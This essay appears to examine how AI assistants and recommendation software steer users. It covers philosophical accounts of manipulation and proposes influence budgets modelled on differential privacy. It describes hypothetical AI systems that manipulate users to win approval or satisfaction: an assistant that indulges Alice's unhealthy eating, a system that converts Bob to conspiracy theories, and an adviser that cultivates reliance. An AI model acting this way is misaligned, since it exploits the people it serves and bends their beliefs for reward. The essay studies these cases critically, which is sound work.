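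The opioid case is weak evidence that ignoring the software could be the better choice. Practice Fusion's own analysis found that about 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids later reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients with the most stubborn pain, so the figure does not prove that other treatments would have worked better, but it gave doctors no reason to move more patients to extended-release opioids.

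For low-risk decisions, a firm could test its overrides. Whenever a buyer wanted to change a suggested order, the system would record her figure and choose at random whether to use hers or the software's. After a few hundred cases, the firm would know which led to less waste. Repeating the test each year would also show whether the buyers were losing their skill.

### Design and drift

Practice Fusion designed its alerts to steer doctors' prescribing. The company calculated how much the sponsor would earn from the extra prescriptions, and the sponsor's marketing staff helped choose the options that doctors saw. One Practice Fusion employee reported that the sponsor kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

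In the rental market, it is less clear who chose the direction. The government alleged that RealPage designed its software to align prices and that landlords knew this. But higher rents do not by themselves prove collusion. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change prices even if every landlord still acts in its own interest. A landlord may also have subscribed to the software just to save time, without wanting rents to rise across the city. A citywide rise would then resemble the closure of Kahn's railway, which no passenger had voted for.

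The fuel market is the closest of the three to drift that nobody chose. Each brand may have wanted only a better way to set its own prices. The study does not show that anyone planned the higher margins in two-station markets, but it cannot rule that out, because prices and margins do not show what the companies intended.

Drift can also occur in a public body with no profit motive. Suppose a benefits office has two districts, and 5 percent of claims in each contain an error. Each month, its software recommends how to divide 1,000 checks between the districts, in proportion to the errors found in each the month before. By chance, it starts with 600 checks in the north and 400 in the south. Staff find about 30 errors in the north and 20 in the south, so the software again recommends 600 and 400. As long as staff follow this split, the office's records will keep supporting it, although claims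 in the north are no more likely to contain errors.

Staff could correct this without knowing what caused it. If they split 15 percent of the checks evenly between the districts and followed the software for the rest, the north's share of checks would fall from 60 percent to about 51 percent within a year. The office could also compare the districts by the share of checks that find an error, which is 5 percent in both, instead of by the number of errors found. But staff who have followed the recommendations for years may have little reason to think of that comparison.

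General-purpose assistants make such drift harder to trace. Ordering software can record whether a buyer accepted its figure, but if an official asks a chatbot to summarise three proposals and then recommends one to a minister, there may be no record of which parts of the summary influenced the choice. If officials in several departments use the same model, a slight bias in the model towards one kind of proposal could influence all their recommendations, although each department would see only its own recommendations.

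## Are accurate answers that a user asked for a form of steering?

Practice Fusion meant its opioid alerts to steer doctors, but the office worker's assistant is a harder case. Suppose that all 7,300 answers were accurate, that she asked for every one, and that nobody wanted her to change jobs. There is a simple argument that such answers do not steer her:

1. Each answer is accurate.
2. She asked for each answer.
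3. An accurate answer that she asked for respects her autonomy, meaning her capacity to make her own choices for her own reasons.
4. If every act in a series respects her autonomy, the whole series does too.
5. Influence that respects her autonomy is not steering.

The conclusion depends on the last step, which is easy to overlook and doubtful. Steering is influence that moves someone towards particular outcomes. A mountain guide who leads a hiker to the summit she asked for steers her while respecting her autonomy. So the first four steps could at most show that the answers do not steer the office worker in an objectionable way. Most philosophical work on this subject is about manipulation, a word people normally use as a criticism, rather than about steering in general.

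The first two steps can also fail. Chatbots make mistakes, and clicking on a suggested question is a weaker kind of request than thinking of one. But the argument has problems even if every answer is accurate and she typed every question herself.

### True answers that mislead

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant what a rival firm pays for her kind of work. The assistant correctly replies that the rival pays 12 percent more, but doesn't mention that it offers only one-year contracts. If she resigns because she thinks the new job is otherwise the same, an accurate answer to her question has led her to a choice she might not have made had she known about the contracts.

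A true statement can also serve somebody else's purpose. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and plans an evening of drinking that he knows he should avoid. His friends share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads them and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues conclude that his friends manipulated him because they secretly influenced his decision for their own purpose, even though he agrees that not drinking was the better choice.

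The friends sent those articles without being asked, but the plot would have worked just as well if he had asked them for something to read that evening and they had sent the same ones. His request would have shown that he wanted something to read, but not that he accepted their reason for choosing those articles.

A defender of the argument could reply that every answer has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a similar defence of doctors, who have to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, or at least give one first. According to this defence, choosing the wording deliberately is not manipulative because some influence is unavoidable. The entry's counterexample is a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle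 him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

That answer addresses deliberate selection, but an assistant's selection may be accidental. Susser and colleagues point out that nobody can examine every influence on a decision, so people rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers assume that health officials put graphic warnings on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. They would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to get them to drink instead. The office worker probably assumes that the assistant mentions whatever matters most to her question. If it actually mentions whatever users tend to like, her assumption is wrong, whether or not anyone planned the selection that way.

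An accurate answer that a user asked for respects her autonomy only if the assistant chose its content in roughly the way she would expect. An answer about train times will usually pass this test, but a fact-checker could not tell from the text alone whether an answer about her career does.

### Agreeing to each answer

Suppose a friend asks the office worker if he can sleep on her sofa tonight, and she says yes. He asks again every day, and 200 nights later he is living with her. She agreed to each night, just as Quinn's self-torturer agreed to each turn of the dial, but she never agreed to have a lodger.

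She would notice the friend's toothbrush, though, and could say no on any evening. Because she can see the total growing, her later agreement is some evidence that she accepts it. She can't see a year of small changes in her beliefs and wants add up in the same way.

Manipulation can also arise from a series of acts that are each harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists continual nagging as a common manipulative tactic, but asking someone once to do the washing-up is not nagging. The repetition makes the requests objectionable, so a series of respectful acts need not be respectful as a whole. But nagging is unwelcome and obvious, while the office worker wants her answers and may not notice how they influence her.

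Li and colleagues give an example closer to hers. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep validating the same interpretation until the user finds it harder to consider other interpretations. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. They add that such conversations can become harmful even when the user and the system are both pursuing goals that seem reasonable.

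A realistic requirement is that users can find out roughly how an AI system's answers are affecting them and then change course. Requiring consent to the combined effect of the answers would be too demanding. People who join a library don't agree in advance to how reading 500 novels will change them, and nobody could tell them what those changes will be.

Giving users control over personalisation might help. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) distinguish systems that ask users for their preferences, which involves users in active reflection, from systems that infer preferences from what users do, which leaves them passive. They think personalisation can increase autonomy by giving users more control, but don't claim that it necessarily leads to outcomes those users would endorse on reflection.

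### Does steering need an aim?

If the articles about calories had appeared in the drinker's feed by chance, he would have read the same words and stayed sober, but he would have had no reason to feel tricked. This comparison is probably the best argument for the view that steering requires an aim.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, and hold that the influencer must intend it to be hidden. They argue that people know some causes of their experience lie outside their awareness, but do not expect others to meddle deliberately in their decisions. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting people's weaknesses as decision-makers. An assistant that remembers its user could make such targeting easier.

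Other philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a deliberate plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. For Marcia Baron, it can be enough that someone aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how.

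Software is a difficult case for any view that manipulation requires intent. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that lead people to buy more or stay longer. It could end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that technology can manipulate only in a looser sense. Another is to hold the designers responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent such tactics. Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* warns that well-meaning people who use AI to influence others may also start manipulating them without realising it.

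### Steering as reliable control

One could say that an assistant steers its users if it reliably brings them to some outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. We can likewise say that a thermostat controls a room's temperature without deciding whether it wants to. On this view, the algorithm can count as steering people even if it has no intentions. The encyclopedia lists dropping the requirement of intent as a possible response to such cases, but adds that many people will probably find this unappealing. Sapir Handelman's account also considers control, classifying influences partly by how much of it they exert.

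An assistant can have a lot of influence without this kind of control. Suppose that, without an assistant, 100 workers' estimates of their chance of being happier in another job would be spread evenly from 20 to 70 percent. One assistant raises every estimate by 20 points. A second moves every estimate to between 64 and 66 percent, raising the lowest by about 45 points and lowering the highest by about five. Both assistants raise the average estimate by 20 points, but only the second controls where people end up.

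However, honest information can also lead people with different starting beliefs to the same conclusion. People who call a bus company with different guesses about the fare all end up believing that it is $3, but they would all have ended up at $4 if that had been the fare. An assistant that brought workers to 65 percent however well their firms treated them would be much more worrying. To distinguish steering from honest information, we need to know what people would have ended up believing if the facts had been different, as well as what they believed at the start.

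### Influence through a person's reasons

Suppose two friends want the office worker to apply for a job, and both are sure to succeed. One shows her the salary and the contract. The other waits until after a humiliating meeting to tell her that nobody at her firm respects her. Both friends have an aim and control over whether she applies, but only the first gives her a fair chance to weigh the reasons for and against applying. This suggests that what matters is whether influence works through a person's reasons.

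The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of manipulation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one.

It is hard to say exactly when influence fails this test. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking appeal to feelings and may contain no new information, but they do not seem obviously manipulative. If influence failed only when it bypassed reasoning altogether, someone could mislead the office worker with selected truths and still pass, because she would reason about each one.

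Moti Gorin avoids the second problem by saying that manipulators deliberately influence people in ways that fail to track reasons, even if the person being influenced still reasons well. For a series of answers, this suggests asking whether the assistant would have said something different if the office worker's reasons had been different. Suppose her pension mattered more to her than her pay. If the assistant would still have mentioned pay 80 times out of 100, it did not choose what to mention by tracking her reasons.

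Gorin's definition still requires the failure to be deliberate. Michael Klenk's requires only that someone influence a person carelessly, without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to her. Both definitions leave open which reasons count. The assistant could follow what is good for her, what she says she wants, or what she would want after thinking longer, and these may favor different jobs.

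### Four cases

Particular cases make the differences between these views clearer. In the third and fourth cases below, the office worker leaves her profession after a series of accurate answers.

| Case | Is there an aim? | Is there reliable control? | Does the influence follow her reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference librarian | Only to find what she asks for | No | Yes |
| Navigation app | Yes, her own destination | Yes | Yes |
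| Adviser who wants her to change career | Yes | Yes, if he can adapt | No |
| System trained on approval | Not a career change | Over approval, not her career | No |

The office worker asks a reference librarian for books about changing career, and he finds her three. The books may change her life, so his influence could be enormous compared with what would have happened if she had no library. But he would have found her books about gardening just as willingly. He does not steer her towards a new career on any of the three views.

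A navigation app steers a driver in the ordinary sense. She enters an address, and the app directs her there, rerouting her if she misses a turn. The instruction "turn left" gives her little reason by itself, but she has good reason to follow it as long as the app would choose a different road if that were faster. If the app secretly sent her past a sponsor's café, it would serve a purpose she had not chosen, and Susser and colleagues would have grounds to call that manipulation.

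The adviser chooses which true things to tell the office worker so that she will change careers. When she loses interest in pay, he mentions her commute, then a former colleague's promotion. He is steering her on all three views, and he may be manipulating her even if she ends up happier. If he told her his aim at the start, his influence would no longer be hidden, and Susser and colleagues would probably call it persuasion. He would still be steering her, but she could consider his aim when weighing what he said.

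Finally, suppose people give more thumbs-up to answers that mention better opportunities elsewhere. A system trained on those ratings mentions such opportunities more often, and it happens to give the office worker the same answers the adviser does. The system does not represent her career as something to change, and nobody at the company has thought about it.

If steering requires an aim, the adviser steered her and the system did not. On the control view, the system reliably obtains approval, and her career change is a side effect. If users started rating such answers poorly, further training would make those answers rarer, while the adviser would look for another way to get her to leave. If steering depends instead on whether the answers followed her reasons, the system steered her as much as the adviser did. Klenk would also have grounds to call this manipulation, because the training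 took no account of whether the answers revealed good reasons to her.

The aim still matters in practice, even though the answers and their effect on her are the same. We can blame the adviser for trying to change her career, but the company only for carelessness. The company could probably also fix the problem by changing how it uses ratings, whereas the adviser would try to get around any obstacle.

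### Would she approve afterwards?

Another way to judge the influence is to ask the office worker at the end of the year whether she is glad of the change, but the answers may have led her to approve of it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up really satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

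In a second example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. He does not want to see them now, but once he believed them, he would always want to see more. The first showing scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. Over ten showings, the total is +800 if we use Bob's preferences at each moment, but −1,000 if we use his original ones. A system trained to maximise the moment-by-moment total over more than two steps would therefore learn to convert him.

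Using the original preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would never stop showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he took it up. An assistant that followed his original wishes would lead him into that life.

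Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve and found flaws in all of them. Some led to undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that in many situations the system could only do nothing. They also point out that the numbers may not be enough to decide which preferences should count, since the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one about a man who hates opera until he has heard some.

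The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. A person deciding whether to have a child cannot simply rely on her present preferences, because she does not know what the experience will be like and may not keep those preferences. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become. She usually knows that the choice is momentous, but the office worker only ever decides whether to ask the next question, so she never gets to consider whether she wants to discover who she would become after a year of answers.

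A better test would cover what she thinks of the process as well as the result. A developer could show her that 80 of 100 answers about jobs mentioned pay, explain why, and ask whether she still stands by her decision. She might say that she cared most about pay anyway, or she might feel manipulated. The test would be imperfect, because a year with the assistant may also have changed how she feels about relying on it. But her approval would mean more if she knew why she got those answers, and more still if she could remember why she had once disagreed.

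### Teachers and friends

Education raises the same problem. Teachers choose which truths to teach, children do not agree in advance to the overall effect, and adults approve of their schooling partly because of the tastes and values it gave them. Friends also change each other over many years without asking permission. If people's approval of an influence counted for nothing whenever that influence had helped produce the approval, it would be hard to defend a good education by pointing out that people who had one are glad they did.

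According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that even manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often benign, with romantic love as her main example. She also argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to make their own choices, so its effect on autonomy has little to do with why it is wrong. If she is right, the assistant could respect the office worker's autonomy and still be manipulating them.

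The comparison with education shows that a large change is not wrong just because nobody consented to the whole change. But schools openly steer children towards reading and arithmetic, so the comparison does not show that the change happened without steering. Schools are easier to accept partly because parents can see the curriculum, children have several teachers, and a good education helps pupils criticise what they have learned. Friends usually influence each other, and each has some idea of what the other wants.

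An assistant could have some of these features. The office worker could ask it for the best case against leaving, and its developer could publish what its training rewards. Her expectations would matter too. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of a relationship. The office worker might forgive her sister for quietly nudging her towards a new job but resent the same nudging from a product she pays to give her information.

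### What would a count of influence have to include?

Suppose that without any answers, the office worker would have ended the year 45 percent sure that she would be happier in another career. The adviser's answers, or the identical ones from the approval-trained system, raise that to 70 percent. An even-handed adviser, who chose facts by how much they mattered to her decision, would have raised it to 58 percent.

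| What is counted | Adviser | Approval-trained system |
|---|---|---|
| All influence, compared with no answer | 25 points | 25 points |
| Extra influence due to an aim | 12 points | 0 |
| Extra influence that did not follow her reasons | 12 points | 12 points |
| Reliable control | Unknown from one user | Unknown from one user |

An auditor who counted only intentional influence would need evidence of what people intended, such as design documents and training instructions. Practice Fusion's plans showed its intent clearly, but the auditor would count a slant that nobody intended as zero, however much it changed the office worker's life.

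To count influence that did not follow her reasons, the auditor would have to work out what an even-handed adviser would have told her, including anything the assistant left out. The 58 percent in the example is therefore a judgment about what should have mattered to her, and two careful auditors could disagree.

To measure control, an auditor would have to study many users. The auditor would check whether people who started with very different views ended up with similar ones, and whether they would still have done so if the facts about their jobs had been different.

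## Can total influence be capped the way privacy loss is?

Statisticians already limit how much published figures can reveal about one person, a quantity that builds up over many harmless-looking answers. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two average salaries, one for everybody in a dataset and one for everybody except a particular person. Suppose the office worker's firm has 50 employees and publishes both averages, leaving her out of the second. Neither figure alone reveals what she earns, but anyone who has both can calculate it exactly.

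Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits such leaks by adding random noise to each figure. Let M be the procedure that produces a figure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the office worker's data as without it. That limit is 1.01 times for ε = 0.01 and 2.7 times for ε = 1. If someone is 50 percent sure that her data went into a figure, seeing the figure can make them at most 50.25 percent sure when ε is 0.01 and 73 percent sure when ε is 1. ε is the most that one figure can shift the log-odds that her data was included.

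The δ allows for rare results that reveal more. Rogers, Roth and colleagues informally describe it as the probability that the loss is much worse than ε (*Privacy Odometers and Filters*, 2016). That description is rough, and Kifer, Abowd and colleagues warn that people often misinterpret δ (*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, 2022).

### How privacy losses add up

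Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from many steps. Under basic composition, the losses add up, so k figures with a limit of ε each have a total loss of at most kε. This holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Advanced composition gives a lower total when there are many small steps. Except with probability δ, k steps of ε cost at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

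Basic composition covers the case where every figure leaks as much as it can in the same direction. Because the noise is random, some figures will point towards D and others towards D′, so they will partly cancel, like the answers about pay that pushed in random directions. The first term covers these fluctuations, which grow with the square root of k. The second term covers the slight average lean towards the true dataset, which is about ε² per step and doesn't cancel.

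Both formulas assume that the analyst fixes the number of steps and the size of ε in advance. In practice, the analyst may want to use a larger ε for one question because of an earlier answer, or stop early. For these cases, Rogers and colleagues proposed the privacy odometer, which keeps a running total of the loss, and the privacy filter, which cuts off access before the total exceeds a budget. The simplest filter, according to *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026), allows questions as long as the ε values chosen so far add up to no more than the budget.

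Advanced composition does not work as a stopping rule in the same way, because it limits the loss after a fixed number of steps. Someone who sees the results before deciding when to stop can pick a moment when the loss is unusually high. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter that is as tight as advanced composition and still holds when the stopping point depends on the results. The analyst has to stop before √(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½Σε² exceeds the budget, where Σε² is the sum of the squared limits on each step's loss.

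A running total can be much more precise if it uses the actual results. A figure that was equally likely with or without the office worker's data has revealed nothing about her, whatever its limit was. But in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) warn that natural-looking stopping rules based on actual losses can fail to protect privacy, because when they stop depends on what the results revealed.

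### From two datasets to two systems

The proof of basic composition carries over to an AI assistant if we replace the two datasets with two systems. One is the assistant and the other is a baseline system, such as a model that an independent body has approved. The history h is everything that has happened so far, including all the questions and answers. For every history and every possible answer a, the developer has to ensure that

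e^(−ε) ≤ P(a given h) / B(a given h) ≤ e^ε,

where P is the probability that the assistant gives the answer and B is the probability that the baseline does. The rest takes three steps:

1. The probability of any particular course of events over the year is a product. It contains one factor for each answer and one for each thing the user does next, all given the history up to that point.
2. Assume that the user's reactions depend only on the history, and not on which system produced it. Her factors are then the same for both systems, and they cancel when we divide one product by the other.
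3. This leaves k ratios, each between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so their product lies between e^(−kε) and e^(kε). A later event such as her resignation is a collection of possible courses of events, so its probability also differs between the systems by a factor of at most e^(kε).

This bound, an influence budget, holds however she reacts, even if she comes to trust the assistant more, asks about new subjects or resigns when her confidence passes a threshold. Results from the models of recommenders and sycophantic chatbots varied with their assumptions about the user, but this bound doesn't need those assumptions.

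The cancellation in the second step also has to hold for everyone else who affects the outcome. If the office worker's manager uses the same assistant, his behaviour may differ between the two systems even if her conversations are identical. The count would then have to include the answers he receives as well as hers. If all 50 employees ask as often as she does, k is 365,000.

Kanwal and Tran propose a cumulative influence budget that restricts how much a user's preferences change, combined with a limit on each step. The limit above instead restricts the probabilities of answers, which a developer with access to both models can calculate directly. Preferences are closer to what we care about but hard to observe.

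### How quickly the bound loosens

Suppose δ is one in a million and ε is 0.01, so that no answer is more than about 1 percent more or less likely than it would be from the baseline.

| Answers | Basic bound | As a factor | Advanced bound | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 6.26 | about 520 |

Suppose the office worker would have a 5 percent chance of resigning with the baseline system. Advanced composition guarantees that her chance with the assistant is at most 8.5 percent after 100 answers and at most 29 percent after 1,000. After about 2,600 answers, which she reaches in a little over four months, the limit is 95 percent, so the guarantee is almost useless. With basic composition, the limit reaches 95 percent after about 295 answers, or 15 days.

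For her full year of 7,300 answers, advanced composition gives a total of 5.2, or a factor of about 186. To cut that total to 0.5, the developer would have to reduce ε to about 0.0011. The formula from Whitehouse and colleagues helps only a little, lowering the total for 10,000 answers from 6.26 to 5.76.

An average-case version stays informative over more answers. It takes the logarithm of P/B for each answer and averages it over the answers the assistant gives, which yields the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Divergences add up over a series of answers, and the user's reactions again contribute nothing. Whitehouse and colleagues use a conversion that limits the divergence to at most ε²/2 per answer for a system that keeps within the strict limit ε. With ε = 0.01, the total is at most 0.005 after 100 answers and 0.5 after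 10,000.

The total also limits the divergence between the probabilities of any later event. If q is the chance that the office worker resigns with the assistant, then after 10,000 answers

q ln(q/0.05) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.95) ≤ 0.5,

which means that q is at most about 38 percent.

| Answers | Highest chance of resigning, basic bound | Advanced bound | Average-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
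| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29% | 13% |
| 10,000 | virtually 100% | 99.8% | 38% |

A system that keeps to the strict limit obeys all three bounds, so we can use the lowest. But a developer who limited only the average would lose protection against rare, extreme answers. Suppose the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance per answer of telling the office worker to stop taking her medication. Under the strict limit, the assistant's chance could be only 1 percent higher than the baseline's. Under an average limit of 0.00005, which is ε²/2, it could rise to about 23 in a million. Over 7,300 answers, her chance of getting that advice at least once would rise from 0.7 percent to about 15 percent.

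*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same divergence to describe how far an organisation can move a vendor's AI system from its usual behaviour. It calls this limit a "deviation budget" and shows that limiting a model's outputs also limits the actions that result from them. The budget applies to one context at a time, so it would still have to be added up over a series of contexts.

### How close is one percent?

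A limit of ε = 0.01 leaves an assistant almost no freedom to depart from the baseline. The probability of any set of answers can differ between the two systems by at most half a percentage point. We could therefore pair up their random choices so that, given the same history, they produced the same text at least 199 times out of 200. On average, at most about 36 of the office worker's 7,300 answers would differ from what the baseline would have written at that point.

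Fluent text makes this even harder. A chatbot writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. If the limit is split equally across a 400-token answer, the probability of each token has to stay within 0.0025 percent of the baseline's. If the developer allowed 1 percent per token, the whole answer could be 55 times as likely as under the baseline. And if both systems always choose their most likely token, they can meet the limit only by giving identical answers, because any answer that only one of them gives has an infinite probability ratio.

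The limit also counts differences that nobody cares about. An assistant that writes "colour" where the baseline always writes "color" exceeds any budget. A developer could solve this by comparing only what the answers recommend, but that would leave out any influence that comes from the wording, such as how confident an answer sounds.

An assistant can't give better advice than the baseline without giving different advice. Suppose the baseline has a 1 percent chance of telling the user who keeps mentioning a cough to see a doctor. An assistant with ε = 0.01 could raise that chance to at most 1.01 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the assistant would need ε = ln 90, or about 4.5, for that answer alone, which is as much as 450 answers at the usual limit of 0.01.

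Someone could set a yearly budget of 5 and let the assistant use most of it on the cough. But a total of 5 is a factor of 148, which would also let the assistant raise the office worker's chance of resigning from 5 percent to over 99 percent. A budget that allows one piece of unusual but good advice therefore also allows almost any change in a decision like hers. Separate budgets for health and work would make the limits more sensible, but whoever set them would have to decide which kinds of influence are welcome, and the formula provides no basis for that decision.

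### What the baseline leaves out

Differential privacy deliberately ignores anything that a study would have revealed without a particular person's data. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues give the example of a large American study that linked smoking to cancer. An insurer may use the finding to charge a young smoker more, but the study didn't violate her privacy, because it took place before she was born. This exclusion makes sense for privacy, where the goal is to protect individuals while still learning about people in general.

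The same exclusion is harder to defend for influence. As in the comparison of two products that lean the same way, an assistant that exactly matches a persuasive baseline uses none of its influence budget. Choosing the baseline therefore matters more than choosing ε.

Using silence as the baseline doesn't solve this, because a system that never answers gives every answer a probability of zero, so any reply exceeds the limit. Carroll and colleagues can measure influence against a system that takes no action because they compare how the person's preferences develop in each case, rather than what the two systems write.

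A small difference can also matter a lot when an assistant has many users. An answer within the limit of ε = 0.01 can change the probability of a decision by up to half a percentage point, which is hardly noticeable for one person. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received one such answer about how to vote, the answers could change up to six million votes on average. A budget for each user would not prevent this, because each user would be well within it.

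### Budgets that refill

Apple's early use of differential privacy shows how a strict limit on each item can permit a very large total. In 2016 the company announced it would use the method to collect some data from people who opted in, such as which emojis they typed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) and found that the loss for each item was 1 or 2, but that the software permitted a total loss of up to 16 per day across the four kinds of data Apple had initially announced. A loss of 16 is a factor of almost nine million.

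Apple also renewed the budget every day, and any unused part carried over, so the permitted total was 16 times the number of days since the user opted in, or 5,840 after a year. The actual maximum was lower, at 14 per day on iPhones and 6 on Macs, where one of the four features did not yet seem to work. Apple also said that it sent no user or device identifiers with the data, which might reduce the risk. Users had no simple way to find out the total. Tang and colleagues found that the daily limit was at least 29 higher in a test version of the next iPhone software. Apple's later practice may differ.

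A daily influence budget could be misleading in the same way. Twenty answers at 0.01 each add up to 0.2, a factor of only 1.22, and a company could truthfully advertise this as a strict daily limit. But if the budget refills every night, the basic bound for a year is 73, a factor of about 5 × 10³¹.

Luo and colleagues stress that a privacy budget cannot recover once spent, unlike a computer's processor, which becomes free again when a task finishes. Influence falls between the two. A published figure stays public, but a change in the office worker's beliefs can fade, so it might be reasonable to restore part of the budget after a few months. That would not be reasonable for decisions she can't reverse.

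When the budget runs out, the assistant could keep answering by giving her exactly the baseline's answers, which would use no more of the budget. It could also release the year's budget a little at a time so that it doesn't run out by March. Luo and colleagues' system does this so that later computing jobs also get a share.

Heavy users are the hardest to protect. When Facebook released data on the web links its users had shared, it limited the privacy loss from each action, such as a click or a like, rather than from everything a person had done. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) reports that this limit was strict enough to give 99 percent of users protection similar to a limit on their total privacy loss. The other 1 percent had taken too many actions to get that protection. An influence budget designed for the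 typical number of answers would similarly give the weakest guarantee to heavy users like the office worker.

### Where a distance limit works better

Social media feeds suit this kind of limit better than free text does, because a platform selects from existing posts and its selection can be compared with a natural alternative. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) compares each feed with what the user would see without filtering, such as posts in chronological order. The platform's feed must contain similar information, which an auditor can check without access to private data. The researchers found that this requirement did not greatly reduce performance.

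*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) proves a guarantee similar to that of an influence budget. If a platform passes the paper's audit, then no test could, in the limit, tell from a user's decisions which of the two compared feeds they saw. Both guarantees hold for every user and every decision, and the auditor doesn't need to know how people make up their minds.

A developer could apply similar limits to parts of an assistant's answers. In the earlier example, an even-handed adviser mentioned pay in half of the answers about job adverts and the pension in the other half. If ε = 0.1 applied only to the choice between pay and pension, the assistant could mention pay between about 45 and 55 percent of the time. This would rule out the 80:20 slant without restricting the assistant's wording, although someone would still have to justify the even split.

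Copyright is another case where a limit on distance can work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023 that developers compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given copyrighted work. If the real model is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the safe one to produce any given text, it is unlikely to copy the work. Even a very loose limit can be useful here. If the safe model had a 10⁻³⁰⁰ chance of writing a particular page by coincidence, a limit of e¹⁰⁰ times would still keep the real model's chance below 10⁻²⁵⁶. The same limit is useless for a resignation that already has a 5 percent chance, because it would allow that chance to rise to 100 percent.

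### Limiting an oracle to a few bits

Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have also proposed limiting the amount of information in a system's answers. They call an AI system that can only answer questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 "low-bandwidth" oracle can transmit only a limited amount of information, for example because it has to choose from a short list of answers. One yes-or-no answer carries one bit.

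Limiting how many bits an oracle can output also limits its influence, measured against answers chosen by coin toss. The oracle can make a yes or a no at most twice as likely as a coin toss would, so k such answers can make a later event at most 2^k times as likely. For 20 answers, that is about a million times. The basic bound for 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01 is e¹⁰⁰, roughly the same as for 144 yes-or-no answers.

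Counting bits is simpler because it doesn't require a baseline model or a comparison of probabilities. It also makes manipulation harder, since a one-bit answer leaves an oracle no room for flattery. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much an answer matters. If the office worker asks whether she should resign, the reply takes one bit. As yes-or-no replies, her 7,300 answers would take up about 900 bytes, less than a page of text, and could still guide every decision she asked about.

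### Capping reliance instead

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines an adviser that can make a user rely on it more. Reliance is the share of the time that she does what the adviser recommends instead of what she would have done anyway. The adviser's reward is her approval. In each round, it can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that increases her reliance.

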